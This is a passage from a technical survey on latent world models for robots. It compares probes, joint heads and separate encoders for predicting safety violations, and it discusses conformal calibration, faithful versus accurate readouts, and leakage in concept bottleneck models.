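A probe fitted only on real latents can't learn the predictor's errors, because it isn't trained on them. It is also easier to fit. *DINO-Foresight* (2024) trains readouts for tasks such as depth estimation on labelled still images, then applies them to predicted latents, so it doesn't need labelled video. However, if a predicted latent encodes the right content differently from a real one, the probe may misread it and make the predictor look wrong.

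Engineers can sometimes remove a known difference between real and predicted latents before using a readout on predictions. DINO-Foresight predicts latents in a compressed form, so *Back to the Features* (2025) also trains readouts on real latents that have been compressed and decompressed the same way. This exposes the readouts to the effects of compression but not to the predictor's errors.

A probe fitted on real latents is therefore the better default for inspecting a forecast, and a probe refitted on predicted latents is a useful check. If the two give similar readings, the predicted latents are probably encoded similarly enough to real ones for the first probe to work. If the refitted probe is much more accurate, it may have learned to read a different encoding, or it may be correcting the predictor's errors. Testing it under new conditions can help separate these explanations. A correction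 learned from balls on a rough floor should stop working on a polished floor, where the predictor makes different errors, but a translation between encodings should still work.

Both kinds of probe are harder to trust on the plans that a planner proposes, because recordings cover only actions that someone carried out. When Caselli and colleagues let their planner search freely, the decoded intermediate goals looked blurred. The decoded images alone couldn't show whether the goals were poor or the decoder hadn't been trained on similar latents. Replacing the goals with latents from recorded futures raised success from 38.7% to 73.3%, which suggests that the goals were at least part of the problem. To label the outcome of a new plan, engineers have to carry it out in a simulator or in the real world, and a real-world trial could cause the collision they wanted the probe to predict.

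## Which design works better for predicting safety violations?

Mootz and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, in a simulated maze. The joint head predicted violations barely better than the probe, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels outperformed both. A separate encoder can be a good way to detect danger, but it doesn't show what the world model predicts.

The comparison concerns safety filters, which check each action a planner proposes. The robot carries out the action if it seems safe and otherwise switches to a backup, such as braking. A latent safety filter makes this decision using a readout that takes the latent and the proposed action as input. A filter that rejected every action would never allow a collision, but the robot would never reach its goal. A fair comparison therefore counts both the safe actions a filter rejects and the dangerous ones it accepts.

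### What no readout can recover

Mootz and colleagues use the term "fiber" for the set of all situations that share a latent. A fiber is contaminated for an action if the action is safe in some of those situations and dangerous in others.

Every readout makes a mistake on a contaminated fiber. Suppose situations x and x′ share the latent z, and action u is safe in x but causes a collision in x′. A readout r computes its answer from z and u alone, so r(z, u) is the same for both situations. The answer is wrong about x′ if it is "safe" and wrong about x if it is "dangerous".

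The proof doesn't limit the size of r, so it covers deep networks as well as linear probes. It also covers readouts of predicted latents, because the predictor computes those from z and u. The same reasoning applies when two situations produce identical pictures and sensor readings, because every encoder then gives them the same latent.

Watching the latent over time doesn't always help. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a cart that balances a pole while moving along a track. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed, and in this simulation the cart's position doesn't affect how the pole moves. Two runs that start with the same pole angle and rotation speed but different cart positions and speeds therefore produce identical sequences of latents. Yet one cart runs off the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other runs off the opposite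 end after 9.0 seconds. The latent model's prediction error is also identical in the two runs, so it gives no warning.

### Counting unavoidable refusals

Latents are continuous, so two recorded situations almost never have exactly the same one. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous action.

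Suppose 110 recorded actions fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of B and C to avoid every dangerous action. It also refuses 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 0.5.

The general proof works the same way. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ dangerous ones. A filter that accepts no dangerous action must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, including the safe actions in it. The overlap is the fraction of all safe actions that lie in those cells, so the filter must refuse at least that fraction of safe actions. A filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly that fraction.

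The overlap depends on the size of the cells, so only overlaps measured with similar cells are comparable. If one cell contained everything, the overlap would be 1 for any latent, and if every action had its own cell, it would be 0.

A high overlap also doesn't prove that information is missing. The cells group latents by distance, so a detail that barely changes the distance may not change the cell, even if a classifier can read it. Mootz and colleagues therefore also tested trained classifiers, which can classify latents in the same cell differently.

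### Setting the threshold

Each classifier gives a proposed action a danger score, and the filter rejects the action if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using dangerous actions held out from training.

Mootz and colleagues wanted their filters to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. They took one dangerous action from each of 598 recorded episodes, ranked them by score and set the threshold at the 11th lowest. If a new dangerous action comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if it takes one of the 11 lowest places, which has a probability of

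11 / 599 ≈ 1.8%

This bound holds even for a poor classifier. Such a classifier gives low scores to many dangerous actions, which lowers the threshold and makes the filter refuse more of the safe actions. After calibration, a poor latent therefore tends to cause unnecessary refusals. The bound also requires a working backup, so the calibration uses only situations from which braking would avoid a collision.

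The 2% limit applies to the average over all dangerous actions. A filter can meet it while missing a much larger share of one kind, such as collisions with a block.

### Three designs in one maze

In the maze, a planner steers a ball to a goal, and a block sits in one of seven open cells in each episode. The encoders receive two camera pictures and the ball's position and velocity, so only the pictures show the block. Each action is five pushes. An action counts as dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The recordings contain 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the actions are dangerous.

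Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

- **Frozen model:** the world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier reads its latent.
- **Joint head:** the same kind of world model trains with an added head that predicts the safety label from the latent and the action.
- **Separate encoder:** a second encoder trains only for safety, and the world model stays unchanged.

After training, they fitted a new classifier of the same design to each latent. In the joint design, the head therefore shaped the latent but didn't make the filter's decisions.

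They also built 600 pairs of scenes to test whether each latent retained information about the block. The scenes in a pair differ only in the block's position, which makes the same action dangerous in one and safe in the other. A filter separates the pair if it rejects the action in the dangerous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

| Measure | Frozen model | Joint head | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
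| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block collisions accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions, as intended. But the filter on the frozen model accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous only because of the block. It made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, rejecting both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116.

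The distances between latents explain why. In the frozen model, the typical distance between the two scenes in a pair was only 0.0012% of the distance between dangerous scenes from different pairs, compared with 1.1% with the joint head and 88% with the separate encoder. The joint head made the latent respond to the block, but only slightly.

The refusal rates are harder to interpret because they also depend on how easily a small classifier can use its input. When the same classifier received the simulator's full state, which includes the block's position and everything else it needs, it still refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. The scene pairs are therefore better evidence about the block.

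The choice of design mattered less when Mootz and colleagues let the filters miss up to 20% of dangerous actions instead of 2%. At the 20% limit, all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions. A filter needs less information about the block to meet this looser limit.

In the planning test, the planner without a filter reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder's filter, the planner reached as many goals, and these contacts fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters reduced wall contacts to 1% or less, mainly because they often stopped the ball before it had moved far. For this test, the separate encoder used the classifier trained with it instead of the new one. The 2% guarantee doesn't extend to the planner's choices, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random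 actions.

These results come from one maze and one type of world model. The frozen and joint designs each had a single training run, and the joint head used only one loss weight. Those two designs differed by about eight episodes in goals reached, too few to show that the joint head made planning worse.

The separate encoder also differed from the world models in ways unrelated to being separate. It was a convolutional network with a latent of 20 numbers, whereas the world models used transformers with latents of 192 numbers. It also learned to predict braking time. Training the same kind of encoder in all three designs would show how much these differences matter.

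### Why the joint head had little effect

The world model used in the maze comes from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that a model can predict its next latent perfectly, and keep its latents spread out, while dropping information that a controller needs to keep a system stable. To address this, the paper adds a joint head that recovers a sequence of actions from the latents at the start and end of the sequence.

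For linear systems, they prove that if this head recovers the actions exactly, the encoder can't drop any part of the state that those actions could change. In their cart-pole test, a simple controller failed in all ten trials without the head and succeeded in all ten with it. The proof doesn't cover the block in the maze, because no action can move it. The block does affect the ball when they collide, but these collisions may have been too rare for the encoder to learn much from them.

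The safety labels may have been a weak signal for the same reason. The filter on the frozen model missed 15.3% of block collisions but only 1.8% of all dangerous actions, so block collisions can have made up at most about an eighth of the dangerous actions. The head could predict most of the other labels from the ball's movement and the walls, so only a small part of its gradient would have concerned the block. Yu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this weak effect, because it assumes perfect training.

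A joint readout had a much larger effect in the cart-pole experiments in *Latent Safety Filters*. Mootz and colleagues trained encoders that compressed the state of the cart and pole into two numbers. In one version, they also trained the encoder on the loss from a linear readout of the cart's position, with a weight of 10. In the other, the weight was 0, which made the readout a probe. They trained 30 encoders of each kind from matching random starts.

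The typical error in reading the cart's position fell from 13.9 cm with the probe to 0.6 cm with the joint readout. Mootz and colleagues also estimated how much safety could vary among states with nearly the same latent. The median variation, expressed as the cart's distance from the centre of the track, fell from about 1.6 m to 6 cm. The two kinds of encoder imitated the expert controller equally well.

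The world model's own prediction error didn't show which encoders were better. It was slightly higher on average for those trained with the joint readout, although the ranges overlapped. Engineers who chose the model with the lowest prediction error could therefore have picked one that was worse at predicting safety violations.

The cart-pole readout had ten times the loss weight of the maze head, a simpler form and a continuous target instead of a yes-or-no label. Its encoder also received the true state instead of pictures. Any of these differences could explain the larger effect, and the cart-pole experiment didn't test a safety filter. But it shows that the weak result in the maze doesn't apply to all joint heads.

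### Detecting danger and reporting a forecast

The frozen model's classifier was a poor safety filter, but it failed because the planner's latent no longer encoded the block. The planner's forecasts therefore couldn't depend on where the block was, and anyone using the classifier to inspect the planner could have correctly inferred this from the scene pairs.

The separate encoder would have hidden the problem because it reads the camera image directly. It can correctly warn of a collision even when the world model predicts that the ball will roll past, so an accurate warning may not be faithful to the world model's prediction.

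The joint design could do both jobs by encoding the block in the latent that the planner uses. But Mootz and colleagues planned with the original world model in all three cases and used the jointly trained model only for the filter. Their test can't show whether the planner would have avoided the block without the filter after joint training.

A faithful readout has the opposite weakness, because it repeats the world model's mistakes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model for a simulated car that had to avoid two areas. The training recordings never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted the result of driving into that area, its images suddenly showed the car in a safe place, so a faithful readout would report no danger.

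Seo and colleagues deal with this by training several extra predictors and measuring how much they disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a limit, the filter treats the imagined future as a failure. They set the limit by conformal calibration on ordinary recordings. This makes the filter safer without changing what the world model predicts, but a warning can now mean either that the model predicts a failure or that its prediction is too uncertain.

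### Predicting a failure before it is visible

A classifier that recognises a collision or spill may react too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use the world model to work out whether a failure is still avoidable. Their classifier gives each latent a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has already happened. They then learn a value V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

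where z′ is the predicted next latent and the maximum is over all possible actions. Suppose ℓ(z) is 0.5, but even the best action leads to a latent with a value of −0.2. V(z) is then −0.2. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the model predicts that failure is unavoidable.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In an example where the arm pushed too hard, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

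Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier jointly with the world model for the block-lifting task and for a simulated car. In block lifting, the filter reduced the share of attempts that knocked something over from 36% to 20%. For a real robot handling an open bag of sweets, they trained the classifier after the world model. A deliberately weak policy often spilled about 85% of the bag without the filter, but all but one of the spills were below 5% with it. Both designs worked, but the tasks and world models were different, so these results don't show which is better.

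### Heating wax and pouring rice

Adding a failure head to the world model may not be enough if the camera can't see what determines safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a real robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C, but an ordinary colour camera can't measure temperature.

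Kim and colleagues trained a failure classifier for the wax task and for a simulated vehicle that could overheat, and backpropagated its loss through the whole world model. With only colour images, the filter lifted the pan in just 3 of 20 trials.

They then trained another world model that still received only colour pictures but also had to reconstruct infrared ones. The infrared decoder acted as a joint head with a much more detailed target than a safety label. A third model received pictures from both cameras.

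| Input | Pictures reconstructed | Information about safety | Pan lifted | Brightness when the filter acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 0.22 | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 0.15 | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 0.85 | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

The information score estimates the fraction of uncertainty about the current safety label that a linear probe of the encoder's output removes. The last column gives the brightness of the wax in the infrared image when the filter took over, and 0.75 counts as a failure.

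Reconstructing infrared pictures taught the filter how to intervene, because the model could learn from the recordings that lifting the pan prevents overheating. But the model still couldn't tell how hot the wax was from a colour picture, so the filter acted earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the one with an infrared camera.

Adding infrared reconstruction to the model's training also improved its forecasts. On predictions 16 steps ahead, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, rose from 0.899 to 0.943. Kim and colleagues couldn't determine whether this came from a better latent or a better predictor. All three models had the failure loss, so the experiment measures the effect of the infrared target, not of the failure head.

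A filter can learn the wrong behaviour from incomplete pictures, as it did with the simulated vehicle. The vehicle heats up in a hot area, but the colour pictures show the damage only after it leaves. The filter trained only on these pictures learned to keep the vehicle in the hot area, where the damage stayed out of sight. The filter trained on both colour and infrared pictures learned to drive the vehicle out before it overheated.

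The rice task had a different problem, because a colour camera can't show whether an opaque bottle is empty or full of rice. A robot tilted the bottle, and the filter had to prevent a spill. The camera shows a spill once it happens, so the latent can represent the failure. A touch sensor on the robot's finger can help detect the rice beforehand.

Here Kim and colleagues trained the classifier on imagined futures from the world model and don't describe using its loss to train the world model. When the classifier had only camera input, it assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. When it also had touch sensor input, this happened only once in 50 trials.

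They then used conformal calibration to limit missed spills to about 12%. With a full bottle, both filters allowed spills in 14% of trials, close to that limit. With an empty bottle, where pouring was safe, the camera-only filter allowed the motion in 18% of trials, compared with 60% when the robot also had the touch sensor. As in the maze, calibration made the rates of missed failures similar, but the filter with less information refused more safe actions.

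### Fine-tuning the encoder for safety

Engineers can also train an encoder for safety after the world model has finished learning. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with keeping the encoder frozen. It tested six encoders on each of three simulated tasks. Five were vision networks pretrained on large image collections, and one was trained with the world model.

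Fine-tuning reduced safety violations in 16 of the 18 comparisons. But on one task, where a car had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, it also lowered the success rate for five of the six encoders. With one network, violations fell from 73 to 49 per episode, while success fell from 86% to 32%. Some of the reduction in violations may therefore have come from filters that stopped the car from reaching the goal.

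Fine-tuning also made the world model's predictor unusable. The predictor had learned to turn the old encoder's latents into future latents of the same kind. When fine-tuning changed the encoder, the predictor received unfamiliar inputs, and its outputs no longer matched the latents that the new filter required. Joint training avoids this because the total loss still includes the prediction loss, so the encoder and predictor can change together.

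Tabbara and colleagues had the fine-tuned filters evaluate each action from the current latent, without predicting what would happen next, because retraining the predictor would have taken much longer. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, these filters had fewer violations than frozen filters that used the predictor. The paper's text says that using the predictor was slightly better for one simulated car, but its table shows more violations with the predictor for all six encoders.

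This kind of fine-tuned filter has the same limitation as the separate encoder in the maze. It may recognise a dangerous action, but it can't show what the world model predicts because it no longer uses the model's prediction. Engineers could keep the original encoder for planning and use the fine-tuned copy only for safety, which would amount to the separate design.

A good failure classifier also didn't guarantee a good filter. One of the pretrained networks, DINO, gave some of the best classifier scores on three tasks after fine-tuning, but filters built on it didn't have the fewest violations on any of them. Recognising a failure in the current image is easier than judging whether an action will make a failure unavoidable.

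### When a frozen model is enough

A frozen model can work well if its latent retains the relevant information. *ContactGuard*, the grasp monitor with a linear probe, combines an encoder pretrained on a broad range of images with a predictor trained on unlabelled robot recordings. The probe reads the latent predicted for just after the gripper is due to close. Each task has about 250 labelled grasps.

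The table compares it with a probe of the current latent and with a linear classifier that predicts failure without an imagined rollout. Each value is the probability that a randomly chosen failed grasp receives a higher danger score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Object | Current latent | Direct classifier | Predicted latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.829 | 0.875 | 0.960 |
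| Box | 0.843 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Pencil | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.930 |
| Towel | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.904 |

The predicted latent gave the best result for every object, although its advantage over the direct classifier was tiny for the box and the towel. The warnings also changed when the researchers altered the proposed action, which suggests that the probe used the forecast rather than just recognising difficult scenes. The filter was more practical for some objects than for others. In live tests with the box, it caught every failed grasp but also stopped 25% of the successful ones.

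*ContactGuard* didn't test a joint head, so a jointly trained model might have done better. But its results show that a frozen model can keep the information a safety filter needs. Engineers can check whether a model has kept it by comparing pairs of scenes like those in the maze. If the latent hardly changes when a hazard moves, they need to retrain the encoder or add another one. If the latent changes clearly but the filter still fails, a better classifier or more labels may be enough.

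## When does joint training make a report misleading?

Joint training can make a head's report misleading even when the report is accurate. The head may use information that the forecast doesn't use, or the predictor may learn to make the head's output correct while the rest of the imagined future stays wrong. Training on wrong labels changes the model as well as the readout, and a head that shaped the latent is no longer an independent check on it.

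Experiments on world models demonstrate the problem of ignored information and the harm from small, random label errors. In some experiments, the heads are right while the rest of the forecast is wrong, but the results don't show that the heads' gradients caused the mismatch. The loss of independence is an argument about evidence, and measurements on image classifiers support it. All four problems are separate from competition for space in the latent and from the errors that probes make on unchanged models.

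### Information that the forecast ignores

Suppose all balls look alike but weigh either 1 kg or 2 kg. The same push rolls the light ball 10 cm and the heavy ball 5 cm. A joint head is trained to report the weight, so the encoder learns to compute it from several earlier pictures and store it in one number of the latent.

The predictor has to carry this number forward, which is easy because the weight never changes. It should also use the number to calculate where the ball will stop, but if that relationship is hard to learn, it may forecast the average distance of 7.5 cm for every ball. The head would then still report every weight correctly, and anyone who sees "2 kg" would wrongly expect the model to forecast a short roll.

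To test for this, engineers can vary the weight and check whether the forecast changes. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, compare two slopes:

S = (change in the forecast per unit of the property) / (change in the real outcome per unit of the property)

In the example, the real distance falls by 5 cm per extra kilogram and the forecast doesn't change, so S = 0. A ratio of 1 means the forecast depends on the weight as strongly as the real outcome does. A negative ratio means the forecast changes in the wrong direction.

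Tan and colleagues simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in mass, stiffness and drag, which determines how quickly a sliding object slows down. Adding training targets for these properties made all three easier to read with a linear probe. But in the model's predictions, mass changed the effect of a push only a quarter as much as it did in the simulator, and the error in the predicted effect didn't fall. When objects glided freely, the probe read drag almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would slide farther.

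In a model without these extra targets, drag was harder to read, but the forecast gliding distance depended on drag almost exactly as it does in the simulator, with a ratio of 1.04.

The weak response to mass is due more to the training loss than to missing information in the latent. Tan and colleagues froze the predictor that had been trained with the extra targets and trained new forecasting networks on its output. One network was trained to match future latents, as world models usually are. Its error in the predicted effect of a push was 0.34, where 1 is the error of predicting no effect. Giving this network the true properties barely reduced the error, but training it directly on the difference between the outcomes of two pushes reduced it to 0.19.

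These results show that a property can be readable but hardly used. They don't show that the model stored it in a separate part of the latent, or that the extra targets made the forecasts worse.

### A correct report beside a wrong forecast

When a head reads predicted latents and its loss also trains the predictor, training can reduce that loss by improving the whole forecast or by changing only the numbers the head reads.

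Suppose the latent contains two numbers, (x, q). The first is how far the front of the ball gets, in centimetres. The second is 1 if the ball has hit the block and −1 if it hasn't. The block starts 10 cm away and slides when hit, so a ball that gets to 12 cm must have hit it. The head reads only q and outputs a collision probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2q))

For one push, the ball actually stops at 8 cm, so the correct latent is (8, −1) and the collision label is 0. The table compares three possible predictions.

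| Predicted latent | What the position shows | Head's collision probability | Prediction loss | Head loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 1) | Collision | 88% | 4² + 2² = 20 | 2.13 |
| (12, −1) | Collision | 12% | 4² = 16 | 0.13 |
| (8, −1) | No collision | 12% | 0 | 0.13 |

In the middle row, the head reports no collision, but the decoded position shows one. The report is accurate, because the real ball stops short, but it isn't faithful to the predicted position. The head's loss is the same in the last two rows, so it doesn't train the predictor to correct x.

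The prediction loss still favours the bottom row, so the mismatch lasts only if x is harder to predict than q. For example, the predictor may model the floor's friction incorrectly but learn that gentle pushes rarely cause collisions. It can then predict q correctly without correctly predicting where the ball will stop.

Engineers can check for this by fitting a position probe on real latents and applying it to predicted ones. They can then calculate from the positions whether the ball hits the block and count how often the head's output differs. They should first make the same comparison on real latents, where a difference would point to a fault in the head or the probe. If the results differ only on predicted latents, the probe could still be decoding those latents incorrectly.

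Hara and Suzuki apply the same linear head to real and predicted latents, partly to address a related problem. If predicted latents and the goal latent represent a quantity differently, a difference in that quantity may not affect the planner's score. Sharing the head encourages a common format, but it wouldn't fix the example, where (12, −1) already satisfies a shared head. Training the head to output the ball's position would push the predictor to correct x.

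Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar mismatch in five released sizes of TD-MPC2, which learns with a reward head. The task was to make a simulated robot run. Vakalis used probes to decode task-relevant quantities from each model's forecasts and compared them with what happened under the same actions. The reward error was small in all five models (0.03 to 0.09). The error in the decoded quantities varied much more, and models where it was larger earned less reward when they controlled the robot (rank correlation −0.90). The largest model was among the best at predicting reward but had the worst decoded forecasts, and its performance collapsed.

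MuZero's training also emphasises the outputs of its heads. *Visualizing MuZero Models* describes the model as learning to predict future value instead of the full next state. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* decoded its rollouts up to 20 steps ahead. In Atari games, longer rollouts produced more mistakes, especially in small moving objects. Some of these mistakes may come from the decoder, so this is weaker evidence than the TD-MPC2 result.

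None of these experiments compared the same model trained with and without the head's gradients, so they don't show that the heads caused the mismatch. *ATM*'s Two Room experiment comes closer to showing this, because a head for predicted transitions created an action code that a probe fitted on real transitions could not read.

Similar failures can occur without any head. Vakalis also tested three LeWorldModel models, which had learned without labels, in three steps:

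1. Check that a probe can read the robot's speed from real latents.
2. Check that the probe can detect how a change in the action affects the real speed.
3. Apply the probe to the model's predictions and compare the predicted effect with the real one.

All three models passed the first two checks, but their predicted effects after five steps were worse than predicting no effect. The overall predicted change in the latent pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85–0.89 to the real change, but the part that the speed probe reads was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7–2.6 times too large. Five versions of another model, PreJEPA, did not fail this badly. Engineers therefore need a matched control before they can attribute a mismatch to a joint head.

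### Wrong labels

Suppose an automatic labeller mistakes the ball's shadow for the ball and records a collision whenever the shadow touches the block. A probe fitted to these labels would give false alarms, but engineers could correct the labels and refit it without changing the world model. Training a joint head on the same faulty labels would also train the encoder to represent the shadow. A planner that compares latents might then choose a different push because of the lighting.

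A single wrong label can have a large effect on training. With the usual collision loss, the gradient with respect to the head's logit is p − y, where p is the predicted collision probability and y is the label. If p = 0.1 and the label is correctly 0, the gradient is 0.1. If the label is wrongly 1, the gradient is −0.9, which is nine times as large and has the opposite sign. In joint training, this gradient also propagates into the encoder.

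Zhu and colleagues tested small random errors in the labels. Their position head learns from boxes drawn around the objects, and they shifted each edge at random with a standard deviation of 1% of the picture's width. Planning success fell from 81.2% to 75.9% with three free balls and from 95.2% to 93.6% on Push-T, and stayed at 70.4% on Cube. They discard the head before planning, so label errors can affect the plans only through the model. In the three-ball task, the noisy labels were still far better than none, since the ordinary model almost always failed.

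A mistake in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows why joint labels are harder to correct than probe labels. The coordinates they used for the reward and value labels were supposed to contain the block's position and angle but didn't. The model with reward and value heads succeeded in 71.3% of Push-T trials, while the model with only the two action heads succeeded in 92.7%. They didn't train a corrected version, so the wrong labels may explain all, some or none of the difference. If the reward and value readouts had been probes, they could have corrected the mistake by refitting the probes.

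These experiments didn't test consistent labelling mistakes like the one in the shadow example. Engineers could test for such mistakes by carefully relabelling a sample of scenes, then fitting a probe to predict where the original labels were wrong. If the probe works better on the joint model than on a matched control, the mistakes have probably shaped the latent. Random errors leave no pattern for the probe to find, so detecting their effects requires retraining with cleaner labels.

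### Checking a model with a head that shaped it

If a simple probe predicts collisions with 95% accuracy from a frozen model trained without collision labels, the model's own training probably made much of that information available. The same accuracy from a joint head is weaker evidence about what the model learned from prediction, because training on the labels also changed the latent to make the head more accurate. Fitting a new probe to that latent with the same labels doesn't solve the problem, because the probe can read whatever the head's gradients added.

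A new probe for a consequence the head was not trained on can provide better evidence. For example, a loose block moves when a ball hits it. Suppose a head reports collisions in 20 of 100 imagined pushes, and engineers fit a probe for the block's movement on real latents. If the probe shows the block moving in 18 of those 20 pushes and only 2 of the other 80, the reported collisions fit the rest of the forecast. If it shows movement in 5 of the 20 and 20 of the 80, the rate is 25% in both groups, so the head's report is unrelated to the block's predicted movement.

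The new quantity shouldn't follow too directly from the head's target. In Zhu and colleagues' Push-T experiment, the head's targets did not include the block's angle, but a linear probe's error on the angle fell from 0.088 to 0.052. This isn't an independent test, because the width and height of the box change as the T-shaped block turns. A nonlinear probe's error rose slightly, from 0.0052 to 0.0062, so the head had made the angle easier for a linear probe to read without adding information about it. On Cube, neither kind of probe could read the cube's rotation, with or without the head, although both could read its position.

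A fresh probe can also reveal harm that the head's own accuracy does not show. For example, the bottom cube became harder to locate after Hara and Suzuki trained a head for the robot's hand alone.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that predicts concepts named by people, then uses only those predictions to reach its final answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this design to knee X-rays. One network, g, predicts concepts such as bone spurs, and another, f, uses them to grade the arthritis. They compared three ways to train the two networks:

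- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, then f learns from g's predictions while g stays fixed.
- **Joint:** both learn together from the answer's loss plus λ times the concept loss, so errors in the final answer also change the concept predictions.

All three had similar errors on the arthritis grade, between 0.418 and 0.435 on a scale from 0 to 3. Their concept errors were also similar. Koh and colleagues then replaced predicted concepts with the true ones, as a radiologist might when correcting the model. Correcting two concepts usually reduced the error in the grade to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint model with a concept weight of only 0.01, correcting its concepts slightly increased the error, because its final network had learned to use values that no longer matched the concepts they were named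 after.

Extra information in a concept prediction is called leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with three independent yes-or-no concepts. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two of the concepts were true, but the model received labels for only two of the three.

When one of those two concepts is true and the other is false, the answer depends on the third. A classifier given only the actual values of the two therefore had an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its predictions for the two concepts must also have carried information about the third.

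A report can also mislead without joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to recognise the digits 4 and 5, using pictures that contained neither. The true concept labels were always "no", so they carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. But after the researchers froze the network, a second network used its two probabilities to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy. A probability can also reflect how much a digit resembles a 4, which differs between odd and even digits. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found the larger problem in joint models. With only one concept, joint models predicted the answer far better than a classifier given that concept's true value, whereas independent and sequential models did not.

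Later work measured leakage directly. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the leakage from the answer y into a concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where c is the true concept and ĉ is the prediction. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H is the total uncertainty about the answer. If the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, the true concept reveals 0.3 bits and the prediction reveals 0.5, the leakage is 0.2.

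Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models that predicted every concept and every answer correctly on a dataset of simple shapes. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with a concept weight of 0.1 still worked as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, but the accuracy of the model with a weight of 0.01 was 67 percentage points lower.

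Leakage also increased when the labels left out concepts the task needed, when the final network was too simple, or when the concept predictions could hold more detail than the labels. Increasing the concept weight reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate how much the predicted concepts reveal about the answer beyond what the true concepts already reveal. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their errors. In synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell as expected, but were less reliable with small or noisy datasets. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage doesn't directly reduce performance, which makes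 it hard to notice without measurements like these.

A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the picture instead of from its concepts, so its concept report can be free of leakage and still not explain the answer.

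Some newer designs appear to avoid the problem. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models after shuffling the concept labels between pictures. The shuffled labels contain no information about the picture or the answer, so accuracy above chance would suggest leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real concept lists are usually incomplete. One bird classifier had labels for 22 concepts, plus 500 unlabeled numbers that could encode any information. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts, and predicted the concepts almost as well as that model.

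An extra training loss penalized the classifier for wrong answers when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. With this loss, about 4.3 of the classifier's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the restricted model, compared with only 2.0 without it. A model with leakage can therefore still respond sensibly to its concepts, but the concepts can't fully explain answers that depend on the other 500 numbers.

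### How far the classifier results apply

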